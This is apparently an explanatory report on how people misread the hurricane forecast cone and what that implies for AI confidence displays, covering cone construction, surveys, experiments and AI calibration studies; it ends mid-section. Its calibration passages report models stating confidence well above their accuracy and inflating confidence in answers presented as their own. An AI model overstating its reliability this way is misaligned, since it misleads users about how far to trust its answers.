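# What misreadings of the hurricane forecast cone imply for how AI systems display confidence

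## How the hurricane cone is made and how AI systems report confidence

The forecast cone, often called the cone of uncertainty, is a map graphic that the United States National Hurricane Center publishes for tropical storms and hurricanes. It shows the probable track of a storm's center over the next five days as a pale shape that starts narrow at the storm and widens with time. Television stations and weather apps reproduce it widely, and it is sometimes the only official forecast product people look at.

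Many people misread the cone. Some think it shows the size of the storm (a size misreading). Some treat places outside it as safe (a boundary misreading). Others look only at the centerline, which marks the most likely track, and neglect the other possible tracks within the cone (a centerline misreading).

Like hurricane forecasts, AI chatbots' answers may be wrong, and designers have tried many ways of showing how likely that is, such as a percentage, a colored word or a phrase like "I'm not sure, but". A confidence display is any indication an AI system gives of how likely its answer is to be right. The cone has been in public use since 2002, and the ways people have misread it suggest errors to look for in AI displays. Whether people make the same errors with AI displays depends in part on what each display measures, and therefore on how it is made.

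### How forecasters draw the cone

Every six hours the Center issues an official forecast of where the storm's center will be at set times, up to five days ahead. Each predicted position is a forecast point, and the centerline joins the points. To make the cone, the Center places an imaginary circle around each point and outlines the area the circles sweep out.

The size of each circle is based on past forecast errors, as the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* (2026) explains. For each lead time, meaning how far ahead a forecast looks, the Center measures how far the storm's center was from its predicted position in the official forecasts of the last five years. It then sets the radius so that two-thirds of those distances fit inside the circle. The Center has used this rule since 2007. The Center's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season*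 (2026) gives the current radii and the changes from the year before.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic radius, 2026 (nautical miles) | Atlantic radius, 2025 | Eastern and Central North Pacific radius, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 12 | 25 | 26 | 25 |
| 24 | 39 | 39 | 37 |
| 36 | 49 | 52 | 48 |
| 48 | 62 | 67 | 56 |
| 60 | 77 | 82 | 66 |
| 72 | 95 | 100 | 78 |
| 96 | 134 | 142 | 106 |
| 120 | 200 | 213 | 138 |

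A nautical mile is about 1.15 ordinary miles, so the Atlantic cone ends in a circle roughly 460 miles across.

This calculation uses no information about the current storm. Eastern Research Group's *Support for the Cone of Uncertainty Social and Behavioral Science Research Project* (2020), a study for the National Weather Service, pointed out that the cone's size does not change from storm to storm or from one forecast to the next. Two Atlantic hurricanes in the same season have identical circles, even if computer models produce similar tracks for one and widely different tracks for the other. The consultancy interviewed meteorologists from six foreign weather services, and all of them welcomed the idea of a cone that would widen or narrow with the forecasters' confidence.

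The Center pools five years of forecast errors because they vary considerably from year to year. Its *Forecast Verification* page (2026) explains that errors tend to be small in years when most storms travel in the low-latitude trade winds, and larger when many forecasts concern storms in the mid-latitude westerlies. Pooling probably makes the cone too wide for storms that are easy to forecast and too narrow for those that are hard.

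Suppose an Atlantic hurricane is moving north, and forecasters expect its center to pass 80 nautical miles west of a coastal town in 72 hours. The cone's radius at 72 hours is 95 nautical miles, so the town lies inside the cone. If this year's errors resemble those of the past five years, there is about a two-in-three chance that the center will be within 95 nautical miles of its forecast position at that hour. The graphic doesn't show the chance that the center will pass over the town itself, which is much smaller because a circle of that radius covers about 28,000 square nautical miles.

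Two days later, the forecast path is unchanged and the storm's center is 24 hours from its closest approach to the town. The cone's radius at 24 hours is only 39 nautical miles, so the town is now outside the cone, about 40 nautical miles east of its edge. If tropical-storm-force winds extend 120 nautical miles from the center, the town will have them even when the center follows the forecast path exactly.

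The cone also omits rainfall and storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes ashore. Henson (2026) reports in *Check out the brand-new hurricane 'cone of uncertainty' graphics arriving this season* that Hurricane Ian's surge in 2022 extended well beyond the cone and flooded the Florida coast as far south as Naples. The storm's center veered toward the right-hand edge of the cone and came ashore near Fort Myers, less than 36 hours after the official track had pointed to Tampa Bay. The Center covers surge in separate maps and warnings.

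### Coverage at one hour and over the whole track

Coverage is the share of cases in which the true outcome falls inside a stated region, range or set. The cone's two-thirds coverage applies to each circle at its own hour, not to the track as a whole.

The 2008 version of *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* also gave a roughly 60 to 70% chance that the entire five-day track would stay inside the cone. The 2024 version gave the same figure (National Hurricane Center, 2024), but the 2026 version omits it.

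The two figures are similar, but they measure different things. A storm that follows the centerline exactly but runs slow could be 120 nautical miles behind its forecast point at hour 72. It would be outside the 72-hour circle, so the forecast for that hour would count as a miss, but it would still be inside the cone because the earlier circles cover its position. The whole-track figure is therefore higher because most timing errors don't count as misses, but lower because the storm must stay inside the cone for all five days. These effects roughly cancel. If a storm had to be inside every circle at the right hour, coverage could not exceed two-thirds and would probably be well below it.

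On either measure, storms often leave the cone, which is designed to allow for this. Yet in a survey of Floridians that Henson cites, nearly half of the respondents assumed that the cone showed every possible track.

### What changed in 2026

The Center changed its standard cone graphic this year and began testing a different way of drawing the cone. Rhome (2026) announced the changes to the standard graphic in *Service Change Notice 26-27*, and they took effect around May 15. The map now shows wind watches and warnings inland as well as along the coast. Hatching marks areas under both a hurricane watch and a tropical storm warning. The cone is now solid white for all five days, instead of stippled for days four and five.

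Inland warnings matter because hurricanes can do great damage far from the sea, as Michael did across Georgia in 2018. Adding them gives the map two different kinds of shading. The white area is about where the storm's center will be, and the colored areas are about the wind that people on the ground may face.

The experimental cone uses ellipses instead of circles. The National Hurricane Center's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* (2026) separates two kinds of error: along-track error, when the storm moves faster or slower than forecast, and cross-track error, when it moves left or right of the forecast path. The axes of each ellipse depend on the 90th percentile of these errors, again over five years, and the agency expects the storm's center to be inside each ellipse 90% of the time. Public comment on the design ran until November 30, 2026.

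A 90% cone is longer than a 67% cone but only a little wider. Robbie Berg of the Hurricane Center told Henson that this is because most of the error by day four or five is in the storm's speed.

This 90% also applies to each time point, and it depends on how the ellipse's axes are set, a detail missing from the public notices. If the axes were the two 90th percentiles, and the errors were independent and normally distributed, each ellipse would contain only about 74% of outcomes. To reach 90%, the Center would have to lengthen the axes, or the real errors would have to depart from those assumptions.

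### Where an AI confidence figure comes from

Chatbots run on large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts the methods for estimating a model's confidence into three groups: token probabilities, the model's stated estimate, and agreement among repeated answers.

Token probabilities are a by-product of generating text. At each step the model assigns a probability to the token it produces, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

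p(answer | question) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token T)

where each factor takes the question and the earlier tokens into account. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95. The product is 0.68. Because long answers always get low products, researchers often take the T-th root to correct for length, and here that gives 0.88. The same answer can thus carry a figure of 68% or 88%, depending on a technical convention that users never see. In both cases the number describes how likely the model was to produce those words, which is only indirectly related to whether the words are true.

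A stated estimate is easier to get, because the developer or user simply asks the model how sure it is, and the model writes a number or a word. This works with any chatbot, including those whose token probabilities are not public, but the result depends on how the question is asked. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) multiple-choice questions with an answer already attached. Average confidence in the answer was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how the researchers measured it, when the answer appeared as the model's own than when it appeared as the user's.

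Measuring agreement requires asking the model the same question many times. If it gives the same answer in 17 of 20 attempts, allowing for differences in wording, the score is 85%. This measures how stable the answer is, and a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it in all 20 attempts. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, a 2026 paper on miscalibration, distinguishes this stability from confidence, the estimated probability that a particular answer is correct.

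None of these sources is a record of past errors, which is the only thing that sets the cone's width. A developer can create such a record by testing the model on many questions with known answers, and then adjust its raw scores to match the results. Without that step, "85%" isn't based on how often the model has been right. An advantage of AI figures is that they can change from case to case, unlike the cone's circles.

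### Calibration

An AI system's stated confidence is calibrated if, among predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. This is the standard definition, as given in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026).

If an AI system is well calibrated, about 85 of every 100 answers it labels 85% confident are right. Chance can shift the count by several answers, so anything from about 78 to 92 would be unsurprising. If only 60 are right, the system is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

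The label describes the group of 100, so a user can't tell from it which 15 answers are wrong. It may also be inaccurate for smaller groups. Suppose 50 of the questions are about geography and the system gets all of them right, while the other 50 are about medicine and it gets 35 right. The total is still 85, but a patient who sees "85%" beside a medical answer should have seen 70%. The cone's circles have the same weakness because they pool storms that are easy to forecast with storms that are hard to forecast.

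Calibration is also separate from ranking, the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. A system that labels every answer 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its labels don't help users decide which answers to check.

Tests from 2026 show that the calibration of recent models is uneven and that most errors are on the side of overconfidence:

- **Multiple-choice questions.** ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 questions. The best two about matched a human tester, while five scored worse than if they had guessed at random and said so.
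- **Document search.** Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. With only the relevant documents to search, Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when it stated 90% or more, but only 13 of its 20 answers in the 80s were right. The test had 41 questions, and its automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong.
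- **Open mathematical problems.** Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. On the 87 that remained after checks, its average estimate was 62%, and it solved 10%. Its ranking was more useful, as a solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time.

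The mathematical result is probably worse than everyday use would show, because a model that selects problems on which it has high confidence will tend to select those where its confidence is least accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in developers' technical reports for nine recent model families.

### Forms of confidence display

The table shows six ways an AI system can display a confidence estimate to the user, each applied to an invented question about when a lighthouse opened.

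| Form | Example | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "1874 (85% confident)" | The whole answer, or one claim |
| Label | "1874. Confidence: high" | The whole answer, or one claim |
| Highlighted words | "The lighthouse opened in 1874", with the year shaded red | Single words or phrases |
| Range or set of answers | "Between 1870 and 1880", or "1874 or 1878" | The possible answers |
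| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but I think it opened in 1874" | The claim that follows |
| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." | Every answer alike |

Recent experiments have used several ways of reporting an AI system's confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues showed one group of participants a bar from 0 to 100% for the whole response, and another group a text with the less certain words marked in darker red. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense had models choose among seven labels from "very low" to "very high". A verbal hedge is wording that makes a claim sound less certain, and it may appear with or without a number.

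A confidence percentage may come from token probabilities, the model's own statement or repeated answers, and users usually cannot tell which. Users also differ in how they interpret the percentage, and this has been tested directly on AI displays. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026), which includes interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151, reports that people interpret AI confidence in diverse and ambiguous ways.

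Only the range or set has coverage in the same sense as the cone. If a system gives 90% ranges for 100 dates, about 90 of the true dates should fall inside them. The general disclaimer is like the cone in a different way, since it is the same for every answer, as the cone's circles are for every storm in a season. This second likeness is an inference from how the two are made and does not show that people read them the same way.

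## What surveys show about how people read the cone

Researchers have surveyed people about the cone since soon after it appeared, mostly in Florida. These surveys are the most widely cited evidence for the three misreadings. None tested an AI display, so any conclusion about AI systems drawn from them is an inference. Some of the best-known figures are also weaker evidence than they look because of how the researchers worded the questions.

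### The 2004 hurricane season

Four hurricanes struck Florida in 2004, when the cone was two years old. After the first of them, Charley, critics said the graphic had drawn people's attention to the centerline and away from the rest of the cone. Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season*, looked at how the public and the news media had understood it. They used four sources:

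- interviews with television meteorologists
- a government survey of how residents responded to Charley
- 101 articles from 14 Florida newspapers
- 962 comments that members of the public sent to the National Weather Service

Researchers found signs of all three misreadings. Some people inside the cone thought they were safe because the centerline did not pass over them. Others thought the storm would not affect them because they were outside the cone. A 2006 guide for boat owners described the cone as the area the entire storm was expected to cover.

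The 962 comments came from an exercise after the 2004 season, when the Weather Service asked the public to choose among three designs: the original, one with dots for the forecast positions but no line joining them, and one with colored circles but no line or dots. The original got 540 votes, the circles 201 and the dots 121. The exercise was not meant to measure comprehension, so misreadings came to light only when people happened to reveal them while explaining their choice. One person liked the circles because they showed the area the storm would affect. Others thought the new designs had a bigger cone, although all three cones were the same size.

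The people who commented chose to take part, many probably because they already followed the Hurricane Center's website. For legal reasons, the Weather Service could not collect demographic information about them. The comments therefore show that some people misread the cone, but they can't be used to estimate how common misreading is among the general public. Broad and colleagues plausibly argued that errors in this group were especially troubling, because people interested in the Center's website ought to understand the graphic better than most.

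The other sources have limits too. Of the newspaper articles, 42% told readers not to focus on the line and 35% tried to explain it, which is evidence of what officials and reporters thought the public was getting wrong. Television stations drew their own versions of the cone, several without the line, and the government survey did not identify which version respondents had in mind. Broad and colleagues did not claim that the graphic caused anyone to stay or leave.

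### A survey of 2,847 Floridians

Evans, Broad and colleagues later set out to learn how common the misreadings are. Their study, *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty”*, began with eight focus groups totaling 54 adult Miami residents. Many participants struggled with the amount of information on the map. Barbara Millet, who ran many of the sessions, told the University of Miami (2022) that some thought it was overloaded.

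In 2019 the team surveyed 2,847 Florida residents online, recruiting them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Each respondent was paid $1.05 to answer 55 questions. Respondents saw a real cone graphic without the storm's name and date, and marked a series of statements true or false. The table gives the error rates Evans and colleagues reported for individual statements.

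| Statement | Correct answer | Respondents who got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The graphic gives the size of the storm | False | 44% |
| The graphic gives the areas where damage will occur | False | 40% |
| Areas outside the cone are not predicted to be damaged | False | 48% |
| The cone shows all possible paths of the storm's center | False | 48% |
| The dotted area shows the storm at its largest size | False | 58% |
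| The dotted area shows where there will be heavy rain | False | 46% |

The first two statements are from a set of five about the whole graphic, and the next two are from a set of four about the cone itself. For each set, 18% of respondents got every statement right. The last two statements are about the stippling that marked days four and five until this year.

The size question may have been harder than it looks. Since 2017 the Center's graphic has been able to show how far strong winds extend from the storm at the time of the forecast. Someone who noticed that feature could reasonably answer "true", meaning that the graphic shows the storm's current size. Evans and colleagues counted that answer as wrong because the graphic doesn't forecast the storm's future size.

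### How much of this could be guessing

People who guess at a true/false question get it wrong half the time, so an error rate of 48% doesn't mean that 48% of people hold the false belief. Suppose a share *m* of respondents hold the misreading, a share *g* guess, and the rest know the answer. Then:

share who answer wrongly = *m* + *g*/2

The survey can't separate respondents who hold a misreading from those who guessed wrong. A 48% error rate could mean that nobody guessed and 48% hold the misreading. It could also mean that 96% guessed, half of them wrongly, while the other 4% knew the answer and nobody holds the misreading. Anything in between is possible too. This applies to the boundary misreading, for which the third row is the main survey evidence, and to the belief that the cone contains every possible track.

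The 58% figure is more informative, because guessing alone can't explain an error rate that far above half in a sample this size. At least 16% of respondents must have held the misreading, even if everyone else guessed (0.16 + 0.84/2 = 0.58). This is the survey's best evidence for the size misreading, although it concerns a part of the graphic that no longer exists.

On a set of four true/false questions and another of five, 18% of respondents got every answer right. Guessing would produce about 6% and 3%, so respondents as a group were not guessing at everything. But the 18% did not necessarily understand the harder points. One of the four statements about the cone was that the forecast becomes more uncertain further into the future, which many people would accept without looking at the map. If everyone knew two of the four answers and guessed the other two, 25% would get all four right.

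Another problem is that every statement in the table is false, so respondents who tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them (acquiescence) would be counted as misreading the cone. Acquiescence could account for part of the 58%, in which case the minimum of 16% would no longer hold. It also weakens the more encouraging result that 80% of respondents got at least three of the five questions about the whole graphic right. Three of those five statements were true, so a person who marked everything "true" would have scored three.

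Other answers suggest confusion or inattention. The map uses letters for the storm's expected strength, from D for a tropical depression, the weakest category, to M for a major hurricane. More respondents said they would be most worried about D (29%) than about M (26%). Random ranking would have put each of the four letters first about 25% of the time. In a similar question about the colored warning areas, 29% said they would be *least* worried about a hurricane warning. Some respondents may not have known what the letters and colors meant, and others may have hurried or ranked the options in reverse. Evans and colleagues required respondents to have a 95% approval rating on earlier Mechanical Turk jobs but report no attention checks within the survey.

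The sample also differed from Florida's population. About 60% of respondents were under 35, and 54% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 30% of Floridians. Hispanic residents and people born abroad were underrepresented. Older respondents gave more correct answers, and better-educated respondents gave fewer on two of the three sets of questions, which surprised the researchers. If those patterns hold across the state, a more representative sample might have done somewhat better. But respondents also had higher incomes than Floridians overall, and people with higher incomes gave more correct answers, so a sample with typical incomes might have done worse.

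Even with these problems, 82% of respondents got at least one question wrong in each set, so few of them could read the cone reliably. It is much less clear how many held a particular false belief and how many didn't know. The difference matters because someone who knows they don't understand the map may look for other information, while someone who is sure that places outside the cone are safe has no reason to.

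People tend to feel that they understand the graphic. In *Developing Experimental Probabilistic Intensity Forecast Products for Landfalling Tropical Cyclones*, Eicher, Halperin and colleagues (2025) showed 1,058 Floridians either the standard cone or one of four new designs. Participants rated their own understanding and took a multiple-choice test. The group that saw the standard cone rated their understanding at 3.98 out of 5, significantly higher than the ratings for three of the four new designs. The test covered where the storm would come ashore and how strong it would be, so it didn't show whether people who felt confident were misreading the cone.

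### Professionals make some of the same errors

Eastern Research Group reviewed 56 works on the cone, and its *Cone of Uncertainty* (2019) describes people who mistook the cone for the area of damage or for the storm's size or strength, and others who watched only the centerline. It also describes a 2018 interview study by Bostrom and colleagues in which some residents of Miami-Dade County made the opposite error from the boundary misreading, believing that anyone inside the "cone of death" was certain to be hit.

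Researchers have found these errors through interviews, laboratory experiments and assessments after storms, so it is unlikely that they all come from badly worded questions. But the 56 works in the review do not each confirm the errors separately. Most of the government works were Weather Service assessments of how particular storms were handled, and many of the experiments used small groups of students, often without explaining how to read the display. ERG also noted that participants usually judged a single graphic, while in a real storm people hear from many sources and the forecast keeps changing.

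Eastern Research Group then surveyed 509 people who worked in shipping and other marine businesses, transportation, energy and utilities, or tourism. Nearly two-thirds had more than 20 years of experience, and almost half called themselves experts. Even so, respondents in all four sectors shared some misconceptions. Some thought the cone's width depended on how uncertain the forecast was for that particular storm. Some thought the graphic showed every possible track, or where strong winds could occur and when they would arrive.

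The final report describes these errors but doesn't give the share of respondents who made them, so we can't tell whether professionals do better than the public. The belief about strong winds was partly right, because the graphic already marked coastal areas under wind watches and warnings, though the cone itself doesn't show where winds will be strong.

The professionals were not a random sample. Weather Service offices sent the survey to their own partners, and the invitation was for organizations that already used the agency's forecasts (National Weather Service, *NWS Hurricane Forecast Survey*, 2020). Many respondents also dropped out, and only about 320 rated the graphic's features. Both the recruitment and the dropout probably skewed the sample toward people who knew the cone well, which makes the errors more striking.

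Respondents whose organizations had suffered extensive impacts from an earlier hurricane were more likely to know that a storm can cause harm outside the cone, and less likely to rate the cone or the centerline as effective. They may have learned about harm outside the cone from that hurricane, but organizations in exposed places may also have had more reason to study the forecasts beforehand.

### Evidence that people understand more

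Surveys that ask for probabilities give a more favorable picture of how people read the cone. In *Effects of Track and Threat Information on Judgments of Hurricane Strike Probability* (2014), Wu, Lindell and colleagues showed 162 students forecasts for imaginary hurricanes in the Gulf of Mexico. They divided the surrounding area into eight equal sectors and asked how likely the storm was to come ashore in each. The students gave the highest probability to the sector the forecast track pointed toward, but also gave some chance to the other sectors, including those outside the cone.

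Students gave about the same pattern of answers whether they saw only the track, only the cone, or both. If the track made people ignore other outcomes, students who saw it should have assigned more probability to its direction than those who saw only the cone. Wu and colleagues noted that a survey of coastal residents threatened by Hurricane Charley had results consistent with this finding.

These findings seem to conflict with the idea that half the public thinks storms never leave the cone, but the questions were different. A student who sees eight sectors and a probability scale may put a small number in each because of the format. A Floridian who marks "true" for "all possible paths" may mean all the paths worth worrying about. The students also mistakenly thought that, in every sector, a Category 4 hurricane was more likely to strike than a Category 1 hurricane, although the storm's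 strength was no reason to expect this in all of them.

In a follow-up experiment with changing forecasts, students played county emergency managers (Wu, Lindell and Prater, 2015, *Strike probability judgments and protective action recommendations in a dynamic hurricane tracking task*). As each hurricane approached, they raised their estimates of the strike probability for the city where it was due to come ashore and generally lowered them for other cities. So people can use a track forecast sensibly when they have to compare places, even if many can't correctly explain what the cone represents.

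### What people do with the cone

Surveys disagree about how much the graphic matters to evacuation decisions. Broad and colleagues report that in the government survey after Charley, between 57% and 68% of respondents in each area called the cone a "very important" factor in their decision. The forecast track was also among the reasons people most often gave in their own words, which is useful evidence because people can easily call something important when a survey names it.

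A 2017 study of mid-Atlantic residents by Saunders and Senkbeil, which ERG summarizes, suggests the opposite. Participants saw eight scenarios that included a cone. The storm's track affected how concerned they were, but most said they would not evacuate in any of the eight. Sixty-one percent said they never or only occasionally used hurricane graphics when deciding whether to leave. Location may explain some of the difference, since a 2013 study in Florida found that most residents used such graphics.

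People also have reasons to stay or go that are unrelated to reading a map. *Influence of COVID-19 Conditions on Resident Evacuation Behavior During Hurricane Ian* (Paxton, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that 50.1% of survey respondents said having a pet played a significant role in their decision. Henson points out that evacuations depend largely on the risk of storm surge. Someone who misreads the cone may therefore still leave because officials say to. Gina Eosco, who directs the federal Weather Program Office, told Henson that people treat the cone as a sign to keep checking the forecast. They can use it that way without knowing what its edge means.

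People can understand a forecast graphic better without becoming more cautious. A recent survey in Florida and Georgia compared the older cone graphic with an experimental version that marked inland watches and warnings. People who saw the new version were better at identifying areas under a watch, but not areas under a warning, according to Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas*. They did not see the storm as more dangerous or plan to do more about it.

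Much of this evidence concerns what people say they would do. Eicher and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Huang and colleagues that compared 38 studies of real hurricane warnings with 11 studies of imaginary ones. Of the 17 factors the review examined, including some that might make people more likely to evacuate, 10 had similar effects in both kinds of study. Answers about imaginary storms are therefore a fair guide to some influences on behavior, but not all.

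The surveys are good evidence that many people, including experienced professionals, can't correctly say what the cone shows. They are much weaker evidence that a particular misreading leads people to stay in dangerous places, because none of them recorded both how a person read the cone and what that person did as a storm approached.

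## Mistaking what the display measures

Experiments are better than surveys at showing whether people mistake the cone's size for the storm's or are just guessing. Researchers show each group a different display of the same forecast, ask every group the same question and compare the answers. Guessing, or a habit of agreeing, should affect every group about equally, so a large difference between groups probably comes from the displays.

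### Expected damage under five displays

Ruginski and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2016 with about 200 people. Each participant saw hurricane forecasts drawn in one of five ways:

- the standard cone with its centerline
- the cone without the centerline
- a cone whose color was stronger where the storm's center was more likely to go
- a single track with no cone
- an ensemble display, which shows many possible tracks

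In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017), participants rated how much damage an oil rig would suffer at places the storm would reach in 24 or 48 hours. For rigs at the center of the forecast, people who saw any of the three cones expected more damage at 48 hours than at 24, while people who saw the ensemble display expected less. Cone viewers were also more likely to say that the display showed the hurricane growing. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) reports that people who saw only a single track did not expect more damage at the later time.

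The three cones had different centerlines and coloring, but all had an outline that widened with time, so the outline is the most likely source of the error. "Damage" is a vague measure, though. A participant who expects more damage may be thinking of a larger storm, a stronger storm or a higher chance of a hit. The ensemble group's answer makes sense if they were thinking of the chance of a hit, because the storm's center is less likely to pass over any particular place at 48 hours than at 24.

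### Asking about size directly

Padilla and colleagues then asked about size and wind speed separately. They analyzed the answers of 179 students at the University of Utah, about 82 of whom judged size. Each student saw either the cone or the ensemble display in 72 trials. A circle at the start of the track showed the storm's current diameter, and a red dot marked an oil rig. The students were told to assume that the storm would hit the rig. Those judging size then picked one of nine circles, each 30% larger than the one before, to show the storm's diameter when it arrived.

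Neither display gives any information about the storm's future size, so Padilla and colleagues counted "no change" as the correct answer. At the center of the forecast, students who saw the cone judged the arriving storm to be 0.69 steps larger on average than students who saw the ensemble display did. If each 30% step refers to diameter, that is a storm about 20% wider (1.3^0.69 ≈ 1.20). The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.33 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 1.35 steps, or from almost no difference to a storm more than 40% wider.

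After the trials, all the students, including those who had judged wind speed, said whether the display showed "the hurricane getting larger over time". Of those who saw the cone, 70% said it did, compared with 39% of those who saw the ensemble display.

The ensemble display has no growing outline, yet 39% of the students who saw it still said the storm was growing. Some probably guessed or agreed out of habit. Others may have believed that hurricanes generally grow, or mistaken the spreading tracks for a spreading storm. Most of these reasons would also have applied to the cone group, so the better measure of the cone's effect is the 31-percentage-point gap between the groups, with a 95% interval from 17 to 45.

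The surveys have no such baseline. In the 2019 survey by Evans and colleagues, 44% of Floridians said the cone graphic gives the size of the storm, but nobody answered the same question about a different graphic, so the survey can't show how much of the 44% was due to the cone.

Students also said whether the display indicated that forecasters were less certain about the storm's path as time passed. The cone widens for this reason, but only 39% of the students who saw it agreed, compared with 53% of those who saw the ensemble display. Most of the cone group also thought the widening showed that the storm was growing.

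Students made a similar error about wind speed. At the center of the forecast, those who saw the cone judged the arriving storm to be 0.85 steps stronger on a nine-step scale than those who saw the ensemble display. The ensemble display caused a different misreading. Students thought the storm would be weaker on arrival the farther the rig was from the center of the forecast, and this effect was about twice as steep with the ensemble display as with the cone. Students who saw the ensemble display seem to have mistaken thinly spread tracks for weak winds, although the instructions said the storm would hit the rig. Showing many tracks therefore reduces the size misreading but doesn't eliminate it.

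These results may overstate how often people make the error outside a laboratory. Only 3% of the students had experienced a hurricane, and they received little explanation of what they were looking at. Padilla and colleagues say that more information might have reduced the misreading. The task may also have encouraged it because the students, unlike people who see a cone on television, had to choose a size 72 times with no information about size, and may have used whatever changed on the screen.

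### Why the outline looks like a storm

Padilla and colleagues' explanation is that the cone's outline is salient, meaning it attracts attention before the viewer has thought about what it represents. When they ran the images through a computer model of visual attention, the most salient features were the border and centerline in the cone display and the spread of the tracks in the ensemble display. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because the researchers did not track where students looked.

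Drawing the cone on a map makes its outline more misleading. Distance on a map represents distance on the ground, and most outlines on it, such as coasts and county borders, mark the edges of real things. A viewer who takes the cone's border for the edge of the storm is reading it the way they correctly read most other outlines on the map. Padilla and colleagues recommend using summary shapes like the cone only where nobody could mistake the boundary for a physical one.

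In seminar slides, Padilla gives a more general version of this explanation, attributing errors to displays that evoke the wrong schema, a set of learned conventions for reading a graphic. Joslyn and Savelli suggest another general cause. People find one definite outcome easier to think about than several outcomes with different probabilities, so they settle on the simpler reading, usually without noticing that there was a choice. Joslyn and Savelli call this the deterministic construal error, and it includes reading the cone as the storm's size as well as errors about temperature and rain. Unlike the explanation from maps, these two could apply to any display of uncertainty.

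### Temperature ranges and chances of rain

In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (2013), Savelli and Joslyn tested forecasts that gave a range around each predicted temperature. The daytime high and nighttime low each had their own best estimate and a bracket showing the range that had an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature.

Joslyn and Savelli recount in their later review that 36% of participants mistook the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the nighttime low, even though a key explained each number. The researchers found this by accident when they asked for the most likely temperature and some people answered with a number at one end of the bracket.

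Suppose the best estimate of tonight's low is 36°F, with a range from 31°F to 41°F. Someone who mistakes 31°F for the forecast low will expect a freeze, although the forecasters think one is unlikely. Participants in the study had to decide whether to issue freeze and heat warnings, and this misreading made their decisions worse.

Savelli and Joslyn tried several other designs, including a bracket with broken lines, a bar with blurred ends and a line connecting the actual high and low, but none helped much. Some people made the error even when the forecast was a single temperature followed by a plus-or-minus figure, although misreading it that way required arithmetic. When the researchers replaced the graphic with the same information in words and numbers, 94% of participants identified the high and low correctly.

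People make a similar error without a picture, when the forecast is a percentage in plain text. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast meant. It means that rain falls on about 3 in 10 of the days that get this forecast. About two-thirds of respondents in New York chose the answer closest to this, but only one-third to one-fifth did in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan. The most common answer in those four cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time. Others thought it would rain in 30% of the region.

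People who give either wrong answer mistake a probability for a quantity of rain. They think rain is certain and only how long it will last or where it will fall is uncertain.

*Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change* (Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig, 2020) repeated the question with a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany. Only 23% chose the correct answer, while 47% chose the share of the area. Guessing among the three options would produce about 33% correct answers, so guessing alone can't explain this result, though it could explain the results of some of the cone surveys. Of 144 experts at the German weather service, 21% also chose the share of the area.

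How many people make this error depends on the answers they can choose from. In a 1980 survey of 79 people in Oregon, mostly college students, only 3% took the chance of rain to mean a share of the time, and 3% a share of the area. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that one reason for the difference may be that the Oregon survey's options were longer and more carefully worded than their own. But the confusion is not limited to Europe. In the University of Washington article *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), Susan Joslyn said that many people think a 20% chance of rain means it will rain over 20% of the area or for 20% of the time.

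Misunderstanding a percentage doesn't always change what people do. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be for them to take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% for those who understood the forecast, 54% for those who thought the percentage meant how much of the time it would rain, and 51% for those who thought it meant how much of the area would get rain. These differences are small, and whether to take an umbrella is a minor decision.

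The same paper gives a medical example with larger effects. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30 to 50% chance of a sexual problem, meaning that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many patients thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50% of their own sexual encounters. They became less anxious when the psychiatrist began describing the risk as the number of patients affected out of ten. Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that the original statement lacked a reference class, the set of cases a percentage refers to. Listeners supply their own reference class when the speaker doesn't give one.

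### What users take "85%" to mean

An AI confidence percentage usually lacks a reference class too. In March 2025, Augenstein and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, about mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. In one design, the first reply showed 85% confidence and the next reply showed 30%.

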